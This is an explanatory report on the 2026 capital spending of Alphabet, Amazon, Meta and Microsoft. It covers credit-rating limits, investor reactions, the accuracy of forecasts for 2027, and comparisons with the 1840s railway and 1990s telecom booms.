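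S&P also sets a limit on how much a company can owe before its rating is at risk. It compares debt, leases and similar commitments with EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Microsoft's limit is one year of EBITDA, according to Nangle (2026) in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*. Nangle reports that Amazon could pass the limit for its AA rating by 2027 unless earnings rise or capex slows, while Alphabet is well below its limit. Passing a limit doesn't automatically lower a rating, because a committee makes each decision.

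On 30 October, S&P changed its outlook on Meta's rating from stable to negative but kept the rating at AA-, its fourth-highest grade. A negative outlook means S&P could lower the rating within two years, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). Meta would still be a safe borrower by S&P's standards if its rating fell by one grade.

| S&P's forecast for Meta, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
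|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 140 | More than 225 | 252 |
| Free cash flow | −22 | −71 | −39 |

S&P thinks Meta's debt could exceed its annual EBITDA as early as 2027, up from about a tenth of it in 2025, which would pass the limit for its current rating (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*). Estrada attributes the increase largely to leased data centres, so S&P's calculation includes campuses kept off the balance sheet. The same should apply to the leases that Microsoft moved out of capex in July. S&P is also unsure when Meta's new products will earn more than they cost. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's AI spending was already increasing engagement and producing better returns for businesses.

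Debt is still low compared with earnings, especially at Alphabet. Its bonds and loans came to about $130 billion at the end of September, before any repayments during the quarter. Its third-quarter operating income and depreciation add up to about $196 billion a year:

130 ÷ 196 = 0.66 years of earnings

Counting the full rent on leases that haven't begun would double that to about 1.3 years, though Alphabet also has large savings. Bond investors didn't seem worried in June. They valued Alphabet's bonds at about 95% of face value, up from 93% in December, even though the company had doubled its debt. Much of that rise in value came from new bonds, which start close to face value, so the prices of older ones had probably changed little.

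A low ratio of debt to EBITDA is less reassuring for companies that own a lot of servers, because EBITDA excludes the cost of replacing them. S&P also assumes in its ratings that the investments will pay off, and none of the six companies publishes its return on AI spending, Nangle reports.

Some debt may also be missing from the calculation. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said in October that the largest companies might have more AI debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). He was concerned about financing connected to data centres and smaller AI companies. S&P hasn't estimated how large the additional exposure is, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026).

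## How did investors and forecasters respond?

Alphabet's shares rose 10% the day after its April results and fell 12.6% the day after its October results, even though its cloud business was growing faster by then. Investors seem to have cared more about whether profits and cash met their expectations than about cloud growth. Forecasters raised their spending forecasts throughout the year, and by October the research firm TrendForce expected nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Early forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 were each roughly 20–30% too low.

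### Share prices after the April results

The four companies published their results on 29 April after the stock market closed. Some trading continues in the evening, but with few buyers and sellers, so the next day's closing price is a better guide to what investors thought.

| | After hours, 29 April | Close, 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | almost +7% | +10.0% |
| Amazon | Reports conflict | +0.8% |
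| Microsoft | Roughly flat | −3.9% |
| Meta | more than −6% | −8.6% |

The evening figures come from Gerut's *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (2026), and the closing figures come from *Stock Market Update* (2026) by the market news site Briefing.com.

Amazon's shares dipped after hours, according to *Nasdaq 100* (Hyerczyk, 2026), but *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reported that they rose. Both could be right, because Gerut's article came out more than an hour and a half later. The shares kept swinging between gains and losses the next day, according to *U.S. stocks rally to the finish of their best month since 2020* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They ended slightly up, a little behind the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which rose 1.0%.

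Melissa Otto of S&P Global's Visible Alpha told Gerut that Meta's shares fell in a clear reaction to its higher capital spending forecast, and that investors were getting frustrated at how much cash the company was using. When an analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg which signs would show that the spending was on track to pay off, he called it "a very technical question" and said he was watching whether Meta was building leading models and products. JPMorgan then stopped recommending the shares, citing limited visibility into how Meta's AI products would make money.

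### Does a cloud business make investors more forgiving?

The usual explanation for investors' reactions in April is that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft can rent out computing they don't need, while Meta has no large cloud business. *Same Capex, Different Denominators* (2026), a newsletter post, makes the strongest version of this argument. It overstates the case in claiming that the three cloud companies can point to a signed contract for every dollar of capex, because they also buy servers for their own products, such as Search and Copilot. It also wrongly claims that investors rewarded all three companies. Microsoft's shares fell 3.9%, although Azure had grown 40%.

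The July and October results provide a further test:

| Results | Company | Change to 2026 capex forecast | Cloud growth | Shares, next trading day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Alphabet | Up $5 billion | 63% | +10.0% |
| April | Amazon | None | 28% | +0.8% |
| April | Microsoft | First forecast, $38 billion above analysts' average | 40% | −3.9% |
| April | Meta | Up $10 billion | No cloud business | −8.6% |
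| July | Alphabet | Up $15 billion | 82% | about −7% |
| July | Microsoft | Down $15 billion (accounting change) | – | +15.2% in early trading |
| July | Meta | Lower end up $5 billion | No cloud business | −8.9% in early trading |
| October | Meta | Lower end up $5 billion | No cloud business | about −7% |
| October | Alphabet | None | 103% | −12.6% |
| October | Microsoft | Down $5 billion | 48% | Slightly lower |
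| October | Amazon | None | 39% | −1.4% |

Meta fits the explanation, since its shares fell 7–9% each time. In October they fell even though its revenue grew 26% and beat expectations, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026). The shares had initially risen, according to Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026).

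Alphabet is an exception, because its cloud growth sped up each time while its shares went from a large gain to a large loss. In October it didn't even raise its capex forecast for the year. But its revenue was below expectations, its net income fell and its free cash flow was negative, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026). Its Class A shares had their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years ago, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Miller's *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (2026) reports that the company lost nearly $500 billion of market value.

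A share price already includes the growth that investors expect, so a fast-growing company can still disappoint them. Expectations for Alphabet were high before its July results. Its shares had gained about 70% in the previous year, according to 李 (2026) in *继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估*, a Chinese article on the sell-off that followed the results.

Microsoft's stock jump in July suggests that investors also welcomed spending restraint. *Microsoft leads stock comeback from Wednesday carnage* (Choe, 2026) attributes the jump to better-than-expected profit, strong Azure growth and the lack of a big increase in planned AI spending. Microsoft had left its investment plans unchanged, which may have relieved investors who had feared an increase.

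Lower spending doesn't guarantee a higher share price either. In October Microsoft cut its spending forecast again and Azure grew faster than the company had predicted, but its shares slipped. The carmaker Tesla reported flat revenue that month and cut its 2026 capex forecast to about $20 billion, and its shares fell more than 3%.

Some of these moves had little to do with the companies' own results. Amazon fell 1.4% in October on a day when the S&P 500 lost 1.8%, according to JC Post's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026). When Amazon's shares rose in April, they gained slightly less than the market. After Alphabet's July results, seven of the largest technology companies lost $787 billion of value in a day, but Revell (2026), in *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears*, also mentions Tesla's results and uncertainty about the Iran war.

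Eleven share price moves are too few to separate all these causes, but they do show that investors won't accept unlimited spending just because a company's cloud business is growing fast. A cloud business probably helps mainly because it turns new servers into revenue sooner, and it stops helping if the company's total profit disappoints.

Doubts about spending also hurt suppliers' shares. On the day Meta's shares fell in October, the cloud company CoreWeave fell more than 10% and GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, fell 10.6%. A week later, Nvidia fell 4.2% in one day. Even then, the S&P 500 was only 3.1% below its record, so investors had not turned against large companies in general.

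### How analysts forecast capex

Analysts at banks and research firms typically build a forecast in four steps:

1. They start with the company's guidance for the current year and decide where in the range, or how far above it, spending will end up.
2. They subtract what the company has already spent and divide the rest among the remaining quarters.
3. For the following year, they choose a growth rate based on managers' comments, suppliers' orders and the revenue they expect.
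4. Data providers such as Visible Alpha combine many analysts' numbers into an average, called the consensus.

Analysts' forecasts often stay very close to company guidance. In late July, Visible Alpha's consensus for Microsoft's fiscal-year capex was $190.1 billion, 李 reports, almost the same as the $190 billion Microsoft had forecast for calendar 2026. One company's guidance can also change forecasts for its competitors. After Alphabet raised its forecast in July, Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore ISI wrote that Amazon and Microsoft had become more likely to do the same. Amazon raised its forecast about a week later, but Microsoft did not.

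A change in this year's guidance also moves next year's forecast, even if the analyst has learned nothing new about next year. Suppose an analyst expects spending to grow 40% in 2027. Using the Financial Times's February and April totals for 2026, the forecasts in billions of dollars are:

February: 660 × 1.40 = 924

April: 725 × 1.40 = 1,015

The same growth rate produces a forecast above $1 trillion only because the starting point has risen. This helps explain why forecasts of this size appeared right after the April results.

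### The forecasts for 2027

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Companies covered | 2026, $ billion | 2027, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the April results | Evercore | Large cloud companies | – | more than 1,000 |
| After the April results | Bank of America | Large cloud companies | – | more than 1,000 |
| May | Janus Henderson | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | about 750 | – |
| May | Janus Henderson | The same four, Oracle, CoreWeave | more than 800 | – |
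| June | Goldman Sachs | Large cloud companies | – | up to 1,400 |
| August | S&P Global Ratings | The same four, Oracle, SpaceX | – | more than 1,300 |
| October | TrendForce | The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | 957 | more than 1,500 |

Janus Henderson's *Quick View* (2026) shows how much the spending total depends on which companies are counted. Its total for six companies is about $50 billion higher than its total for four. The total for the four is higher than $725 billion, the upper end of those companies' own forecasts at the time. Janus Henderson, a fund manager, was optimistic about the spending and pointed to faster growth in cloud and advertising, but it may own shares in the companies it discusses.

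Gibson reports that S&P expects investment to pass $1.3 trillion "by 2027", which almost certainly means spending in that year rather than a running total. The four largest companies alone plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, so a two-year total of $1.3 trillion would leave less than $600 billion for all six companies in 2027. S&P is unlikely to expect such a fall, because it expects Meta's spending to rise by more than 60% that year.

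TrendForce's forecast includes four Chinese companies that S&P's leaves out, while S&P's includes SpaceX. TrendForce also published its forecast two months later, after some suppliers had raised prices again. The $200 billion gap between the two therefore doesn't show that TrendForce is more optimistic. Arete's September projection of $1.8 trillion covers several years, so it isn't comparable with any of these forecasts.

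Even subtracting the extra companies may not give a reliable total for the original four. According to Telecompaper, TrendForce expects the nine companies' spending to grow by 106% in 2026, which implies a 2025 total of about $465 billion:

957 ÷ 2.06 = 465

The four US companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 by their own definitions, which leaves $55 billion of TrendForce's 2025 total for the other five. Subtracting the four companies' October forecasts from TrendForce's 2026 total leaves $217–237 billion for the other five, about four times as much. An increase that large seems unlikely, so TrendForce probably uses different capex definitions or expects the four to spend more than they have forecast.

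TrendForce raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion to its total for that year. If the four companies' spending also grew by 60%, it would reach $1.15–1.18 trillion in 2027. It would have to grow by 35–39% to reach $1 trillion.

The four companies spent about $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that level would come to $841 billion, 14–17% above their 2026 forecasts. Their comments about 2027 also suggest that spending will keep growing.

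### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025 that analysts had expected capex at the largest cloud companies to grow by about 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, but it grew by more than 50% each time. The bank put the consensus forecast for 2026 at $527 billion. The table compares these forecasts with actual and planned spending, using the Financial Times's totals for 2025 and the four companies' October plans for 2026, with Microsoft's reclassified leases added back.

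| Year | Early forecast | Outcome | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Growth of about 20% | Growth of more than 50% | at least 20% |
| 2025 | Growth of about 20% | Growth of 67% | about 28% |
| 2026 | $527 billion | $735–755 billion planned | 28–30% |

The last column gives the gap as a share of actual or planned spending. It is approximate because the forecasts may cover a slightly different group of companies, and the 2026 figure is still a plan.

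Forecasts became more accurate once the companies had published guidance. The Financial Times's February total of $660 billion was 10–13% below the October plans. *Same Capex, Different Denominators* gives $650 billion as the usual analysts' figure in mid-April, which was 12–14% below those plans. The companies' own April forecasts totaled $725 billion, only 1–4% below them.

Amazon's and Microsoft's first spending forecasts for 2026 were also much higher than analysts had expected. This suggests that analysts were too cautious before the companies gave them a number, rather than that they misread numbers they already had.

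Higher prices were part of the reason forecasts for 2026 were too low. If price increases added $50–100 billion to the four companies' spending, they could explain between a quarter and almost half of the gap between the $527 billion consensus and the October plans. An analyst could have predicted the number of servers the companies would buy almost correctly and still have missed total spending by a wide margin.

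Three low forecasts in a row are weak evidence that the 2027 forecasts are also too low. In early 2025, analysts assumed growth of about 20%, which left plenty of room for spending to exceed their forecasts. TrendForce now assumes 60%. If spending grew by 40% instead, that would still be a very large increase, but TrendForce's forecast would be 14% too high.

### What could make the 2027 forecasts wrong?

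On 22 October, Lam Research, which makes machines for chip factories, warned that supply-chain problems would delay shipments, and its shares fell almost 12%. Late machines mean less new chip production, which could limit how many servers cloud companies can buy in 2027 and after. A shortage can raise or lower their spending, because it cuts the number of servers they receive but raises the price of each one. It can also move spending between years, as with the Microsoft capacity that slipped from 2026 into the first half of 2027.

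Meta offered up to $25 billion of bonds the day after its April results and received orders for $96 billion, according to *Same Capex, Different Denominators*. The post also cites a Bank of England estimate that outside investors, mostly lenders, would finance about half of AI infrastructure spending over the next five years. 李 reports that Amazon's long-term debt rose 81% in the first quarter, to $119 billion.

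Borrowing has since become more expensive. The interest rate on 10-year US government bonds, which influences what companies pay, was 4.38% at the end of April. It passed 5.30% in October, the highest since 2002, before easing to 4.93% by the end of the month. An extra percentage point on $50 billion of debt costs $500 million a year, which Amazon or Alphabet could easily afford. Higher rates are a bigger problem for smaller cloud companies and for developers that borrow most of the cost of a data centre. The largest companies rent some of their capacity from these firms.

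A lower share price also makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. After a 12.6% fall, Alphabet has to sell 14% more shares to raise the same amount.

**Limits on AI development.** In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the most advanced AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under it, governments could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

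These proposals would probably have little effect on capex in 2027. None is law, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. A wait of two or three months is short compared with the two to three years it takes to build a data centre, and cloud companies could keep renting computing to customers who use existing models. A stricter limit that lasted for years would matter much more, because OpenAI and Anthropic account for over a third of the three cloud companies' backlog and might need less computing for training. Cloud companies could cut chip orders before such a limit took effect.

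## Does the spending resemble earlier investment bubbles?

The spending resembles the telecom boom of the late 1990s in its speed and, increasingly, in its use of debt. But AI computing is still scarce, whereas most of the fibre-optic cable that telecom companies laid sat unused for years. The four companies also earn far more than most of those telecom companies did. Their shares could still be overpriced, even if every data centre is full.

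### Spending as a share of revenue

The table shows capital intensity over the past ten years, based on the companies' annual reports and their latest quarterly results.

| Capex ÷ revenue | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 11% | 15% | 11% | 23% | 40% |
| Amazon | 5% | 5% | 11% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 16% | 22% | 27% | 36% | about 54% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 11% | 12% | 23% | 43% |

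Microsoft's annual figures cover fiscal years ending in June and count only cash purchases. Amazon's early figures are too low because it acquired many of its servers through finance leases at the time. With those leases included, its 2016 ratio would be about 9%.

Most of the rise is recent. Alphabet's ratio was no higher in 2022 than in 2016, but it reached 32% in the first quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third. In February, the credit research firm CreditSights forecast full-year ratios of 54% for Meta, 47% for Microsoft, 46% for Alphabet and 25% for Amazon, according to Silicon Canals. Amazon's third-quarter ratio was far above its full-year forecast from CreditSights, but the company's own forecast implies much lower spending in the fourth quarter.

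These are high ratios even for industries that own a lot of equipment. Verizon, one of the largest US phone companies, spent about 27% of its revenue on capex in 2000. The oil company Chevron spent about 18% in 2013, near the peak of an oil investment boom, and the electricity supplier Duke Energy spent about 40% in 2024. Some telecom start-ups had much higher ratios. Level 3, which was building a fibre network across the US, spent more than four times its revenue in 2000.

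Three of the four companies now invest about the same share of their revenue as an electric utility, and Meta invests more. A utility can keep this up because its power lines last for decades and regulators set prices that let it recover the cost. The technology companies spend most of their money on servers, which have much shorter lives, so spending at this rate makes sense only if revenue keeps growing. If Alphabet kept spending 40% of its revenue on capex and its revenue stopped growing, its depreciation would eventually rise to 40% of revenue, from about 7% in the third quarter. That increase is about as much as Alphabet's entire operating income, which was about 32% of revenue in the same quarter.

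### Spending as a share of the economy

In February, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that the four companies and Oracle would spend $646 billion in 2026. That is roughly 2% of US GDP. On the same basis, the four companies' October forecasts come to about 2.3%, even without Oracle.

Some of that money goes abroad. Epoch AI estimates that about 70% of large cloud companies' capex is spent in the US, which lowers the 2.3% of GDP to 1.6%. Many of the chips and servers are imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. If servers made up 60% of the US spending and were all imported, only about 0.6% of GDP would go to American products. That figure is too low, because American companies design most of the chips, but the spending still supports the US economy less than its size suggests.

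In August, Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, compared data centres with two earlier booms:

| Share of US GDP | Peak | Rise during the boom, percentage points | Fastest rise, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 1.2% (2000) | 0.4 | about 0.15 |
| Housing | 6.6% (2005) | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Data centres | 3.1% (2027, forecast) | 2.5 | 0.85 |

Slok concludes that the data centre boom is smaller than the housing boom as a share of US GDP, but that it rises by more than housing did and faster than either earlier boom. The comparison favours that conclusion because it measures the companies' worldwide spending against US GDP, while the housing figure covers only US spending. Counting only 70% of the data centre spending gives a peak of about 2.2% of GDP and a rise of about 1.75 percentage points, which is smaller than housing's. The fastest rise would still be about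 0.6 points a year, slightly faster than housing's. The data centre figures also depend on forecasts for 2027.

Bloomberg Government called the February spending plans "a boom without a parallel this century". That may be true of corporate spending, but the housing boom earlier this century took up a much larger share of the economy.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was less concerned in October 2025. Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that AI investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with a 1.2% rise in investment between 1995 and 2000, Carrier Management (2025) reported. The IMF's 1.2% is an increase over five years, while Slok's 1.2% is the level of telecom investment in a single year. In Slok's data, spending has risen by about 1.7 percentage points of GDP since 2023, or 1.2 points if only US spending is counted. The rise in AI investment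 therefore now roughly matches the dot-com rise cited by the IMF, although the two sources measure investment differently.

### The British railway boom of the 1840s

Between 1844 and 1847, the British Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of new railway, several times the length of the existing network. Railway investment reached about 7% of Britain's GDP in 1847. The same share of US GDP today would be about $2.3 trillion a year, about three times what the four companies plan to spend.

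*Big Tech Capex Plans Are Ballooning*, a post by the wealth manager Carson Group, puts expected AI capital spending in 2026 at about the cost of the entire US railroad build-out. Dollar comparisons like this, even when adjusted for inflation, make old projects look small because the economies that paid for them were smaller.

Shareholders, many of them middle class, paid for most of Britain's railways. An investor typically paid about a tenth of a share's price up front and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it. This let people commit to more than they could afford. When the companies demanded the rest, many investors had to sell other shares to raise the money, which pushed prices down further.

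Companies built only about two-thirds of the authorised railway mileage. Those lines carried traffic, but some duplicated existing routes, and average revenue per mile fell by roughly 30% between 1845 and 1850. Railway shares fell by about two-thirds from their 1845 peak. The public still had a network of about 6,000 miles, three times as long as in 1843, and passenger numbers more than doubled in five years.

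American railroads relied much more on bonds than British ones did, and sold many of them in Europe. A British railway company could cut its dividend when profits disappointed, but an American railroad that missed an interest payment could lose control of its business. After a financial panic in 1893, railroads that operated about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership, a form of bankruptcy in which a court appoints someone to run the company, though the trains mostly kept running.

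### The telecom boom of 1996–2001

A 1996 law opened US telecom markets to more competition, just as the internet was spreading. Over the next five years, telecom companies invested more than $500 billion in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks, mostly with borrowed money. Slok's figures suggest a similar total, since about 1% of GDP over those years is roughly $560 billion.

The network builders badly overestimated demand. Executives at WorldCom, a large phone and internet company, said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than tenfold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, found that it was roughly doubling each year. At that rate, a network built for tenfold growth would have been mostly empty.

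By 2002, telecom companies were using less than 5% of the fibre in the ground. This figure overstates the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part and extra strands cost little to add. New equipment had also greatly increased how much data one strand could carry. But there was still a glut, with so many companies holding spare capacity on the same routes that prices collapsed. Builders that needed high prices to repay their debts failed.

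WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Global Crossing had spent billions of dollars on undersea and land cables, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake in it for $250 million. Lenders lost heavily, and in 2002 the head of the US communications regulator estimated that telecom shares had lost about $2 trillion in value.

The fiber-optic cables remained usable after the telecom bust. Buyers who acquired them cheaply could sell data transmission at low prices, which helped later services such as online video and cloud computing. *The Capex Cycle*, a research note comparing telecom with AI, observes that "the fiber thesis of 2000 turned out to be right" (2026). The original investors still lost money because they had built too much too early and with too much debt.

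### What would count as a bubble?

People often call any large price rise followed by a fall a bubble. That definition can't identify a bubble before the price falls, and it can be wrong even afterwards. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a blog post by economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), describes how a boom and bust can happen without anyone making a mistake.

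One explanation for bubbles is that investors reasonably pay high prices for shares in a new technology because nobody knows how profitable it will be. They can lose only the price of the share but might gain many times that. While few businesses use the technology, its failure would hurt only a small part of the economy, and investors can protect themselves by owning other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can no longer spread the risk, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the same expected profits. Share prices can therefore fall even though the technology has succeeded. In the rival explanation, overconfident investors bid prices above any reasonable value, and prices drop when the confidence fades.

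It is more useful to separate two claims that evidence can contradict:

- **Overpriced shares:** the profits needed to justify today's price do not arrive.
- **Overbuilt capacity:** owners cannot rent out their data centres at prices that cover running costs, depreciation and a return.

One test for a bubble is whether profits could plausibly grow fast enough to justify share prices. In June, Alphabet sold new shares for about $354, or 27 times its yearly operating income of $13 a share. For the price to rise by 8% a year, it would have to reach about $520 after five years. If investors still paid 27 times operating income, Alphabet would need to earn about $19 a share. If they paid only 18 times, it would need about $29, which requires growth of 17% a year. Excluding fines, Alphabet's operating income grew by about 20% over the past year, so the June price looks demanding but not absurd.

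The second claim depends on chip rental prices and on how much capacity is in use as new data centres open. Falling rental prices alone would not confirm it, because prices for old chips normally fall as better ones arrive.

Weak demand and overpriced shares can each occur without the other. Cisco, which makes network equipment, survived the telecom crash and tripled its annual revenue between 2000 and 2025. But its shares were a bad investment for people who bought at the March 2000 peak, because the price didn't return to that level until December 2025.

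### The case for a bubble

The most convincing argument for future overcapacity is that competition could lead the companies to build too much even if each of them acts sensibly. Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai has said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". If all four companies believe this, each will build enough to win a large share of the market, and they can't all win one. Telecom companies made the same mistake in the 1990s, when many of them laid cable between the same cities.

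Slok is more concerned about what happens when the spending stops. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of US GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, during a severe recession. Telecom investment fell much less, and the recession that accompanied its fall was mild. Slok warns that data centre spending could fall as fast as it rose if demand disappoints. The damage to the US economy would probably be smaller than the fall in spending, because part of that fall would be in imports. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the chips and memory, would suffer more.

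Other critics focus on how the spending changes the companies. Investors used to value Meta highly in part because it could grow without buying much equipment. Dec Mullarkey of the investment manager SLC Management told the Financial Times that this "capital-light money machine may be morphing into a capital-intensive incinerator", Tom's Hardware reports. If two businesses earn the same profits, the one that must keep replacing its equipment is worth less, so Meta's shares could be overpriced even if its AI products work.

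Andersson and colleagues think share prices are likely to fall whether or not current prices are rational, because falls followed earlier technologies such as railways, electricity and radio. Their measure of US share prices, the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, is close to its historical peak. It divides prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. But they also say that nobody can know the timing and that prices after a fall could still be higher than today's, so the forecast gives investors little to act on.

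Evidence that customers gain little from AI is older and weaker. A 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA found that 95% of the organisations it studied had no measurable return from their generative AI projects. Silicon Canals notes that the researchers looked at results over only six months and acknowledged bias in their sample. Businesses have since greatly increased their spending on AI, which would be unlikely if nearly all of it were wasted.

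### The case against a bubble

After the April results, Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told the Financial Times that "the bear thesis is garbage," referring to the view that the spending will end badly. He argued that revenue growth justified the cost. Cloud growth sped up over the following six months, so he has been right about revenue so far. But fast growth doesn't guarantee a good return, as Alphabet's shareholders learned in October. Jefferies also has a possible conflict of interest, because banks like it earn fees when companies sell shares and bonds.

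Jeff Johnston, an economist at the US lender CoBank, argued in June that the boom may still be in its early stages, citing strong returns on investment, fast growth in AI applications and optimistic forecasts from suppliers (Johnston, 2026, *Why the AI capex cycle may just be beginning*). The growth in applications is useful evidence because it comes from customers. The suppliers' forecasts add less because chip makers are optimistic when cloud companies order chips, so their forecasts mostly reflect those companies' spending plans. Telecom equipment makers were optimistic in 2000 for the same reason.

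Profits are a stronger reason to doubt the resemblance. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found in its November *Financial Stability Report* that share prices had fallen over the past year relative to the profits analysts expect, because those expectations had risen, according to the Chinese news report *美联储重磅报告* (第一财经, 2026). In the late 1990s, by contrast, investors paid high prices for many internet companies that had no profits.

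This differs from the near-record ratio that Andersson and colleagues report because the two measures cover different periods. Suppose a share costs $300, the company earned an average of $7.50 a share over the past ten years, and analysts expect $15 next year. The price is 40 times past profits but only 20 times expected profits. Investors who think the growth will last will prefer the second number. But it is misleading if analysts are too optimistic, and AI companies' profits don't yet include most of the cost of their new servers.

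In November 2025 the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, also said that the AI boom lacked the warning signs of the dot-com bubble, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). His assessment is out of date on debt, which has grown greatly since then.

### What central banks and the IMF are worried about

Official warnings became more frequent in autumn 2026. In October, Athanasios Vamvakidis and Jason Wu of the IMF named an AI-driven fall in markets, higher government bond yields and cyberattacks as three main risks. They also examined 14 circular financing deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The financing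 equals about two-thirds of the promised revenue. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that trouble at a developer could also reduce the value of that debt.

On 9 November, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey warned of risks to financial stability if AI profits disappoint or arrive late, or if the public loses trust in the technology. He also said AI investment was helping the British economy, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

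Four days later, the Federal Reserve reported that seven large technology companies had more than $3 trillion of commitments that their accounts don't show as debt, including future leases and guarantees (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). That number sounds worse than it is, because it is the most the companies could have to pay, with no discount for payments due many years from now (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*). Most of it is for the companies' own leases and orders, and only about 4% is for guarantees for other companies.

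The ECB counted more than $4 trillion at eight companies, including Anthropic, and said that the rapid shift to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". Subprime loans were the risky US mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out the comparison. In 2007, Citigroup had to take back $49 billion of assets from separate companies it had created to keep those assets off its books. Technology companies now promise to rent data centres from separate owners, who borrow against the promised rent. The ECB also sees similarities in circular deals, loans that outlast the equipment they pay for, and bond prices that suggest investors doubt the credit ratings.

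Data centre debt often lasts for many years, which weakens the comparison with 2008. Citigroup's separate companies owned long-term assets but borrowed for short periods, so they ran out of money within months when lenders stopped renewing the loans. The ECB expects that if AI profits disappointed, data centre debt would appear "gradually" in the technology companies' accounts, which would give them more time to respond.

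The ECB warned that even if AI transforms the economy, a boom driven by credit would probably still produce too much capacity and some bad loans, 财联社 reports. The telecom boom is a good precedent. The ECB also warned that a wave of very large share sales by newly listed companies could signal excessive optimism late in a boom, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

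These institutions are describing what could go wrong, which is part of their job, rather than forecasting a crash. In the Federal Reserve's survey of market contacts, 87% named AI as a risk to US financial stability, up from 50% in May (赵, 2026, *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*). Their answers included AI-assisted cyberattacks as well as high share prices, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how many expect a bubble to burst.

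Banks also seem able to absorb a fall. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says European banks have large reserves and little direct exposure to AI shares. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of AI exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), but that includes loans to established technology companies and electric utilities. But governments and central banks may find it harder to help than in 2001, because public debt is high and some Federal Reserve officials have suggested raising interest rates by half a percentage point in December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

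### How close is the comparison?

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecom, 1996–2001 | The four companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | A third of authorised track never built | More than 95% of fibre unused in 2002 | Shortage of computing |
| Main source of money | Shares paid for in instalments | Debt | Operating cash flow, with growing debt |
| Life of main assets | Many decades | Decades for cables | Five to six years for servers |
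| Main customers | Passengers and businesses | Households, businesses, internet start-ups and other carriers | Consumers, advertisers and businesses, including two large AI developers |

The biggest difference from the telecom bubble is the amount of idle capacity. Older AI chips were still renting at good prices in 2026, while most of the fibre laid in that bubble had no users. Shortages of memory and electricity also limit how quickly companies can overbuild. But a shortage of computing in 2026 is weak evidence of demand for capacity that will open in 2028. More efficient AI models could also reduce the computing needed for each task, much as better equipment let each strand of fibre carry more data. Whether that left chips idle would depend on how much AI use grew as prices fell.

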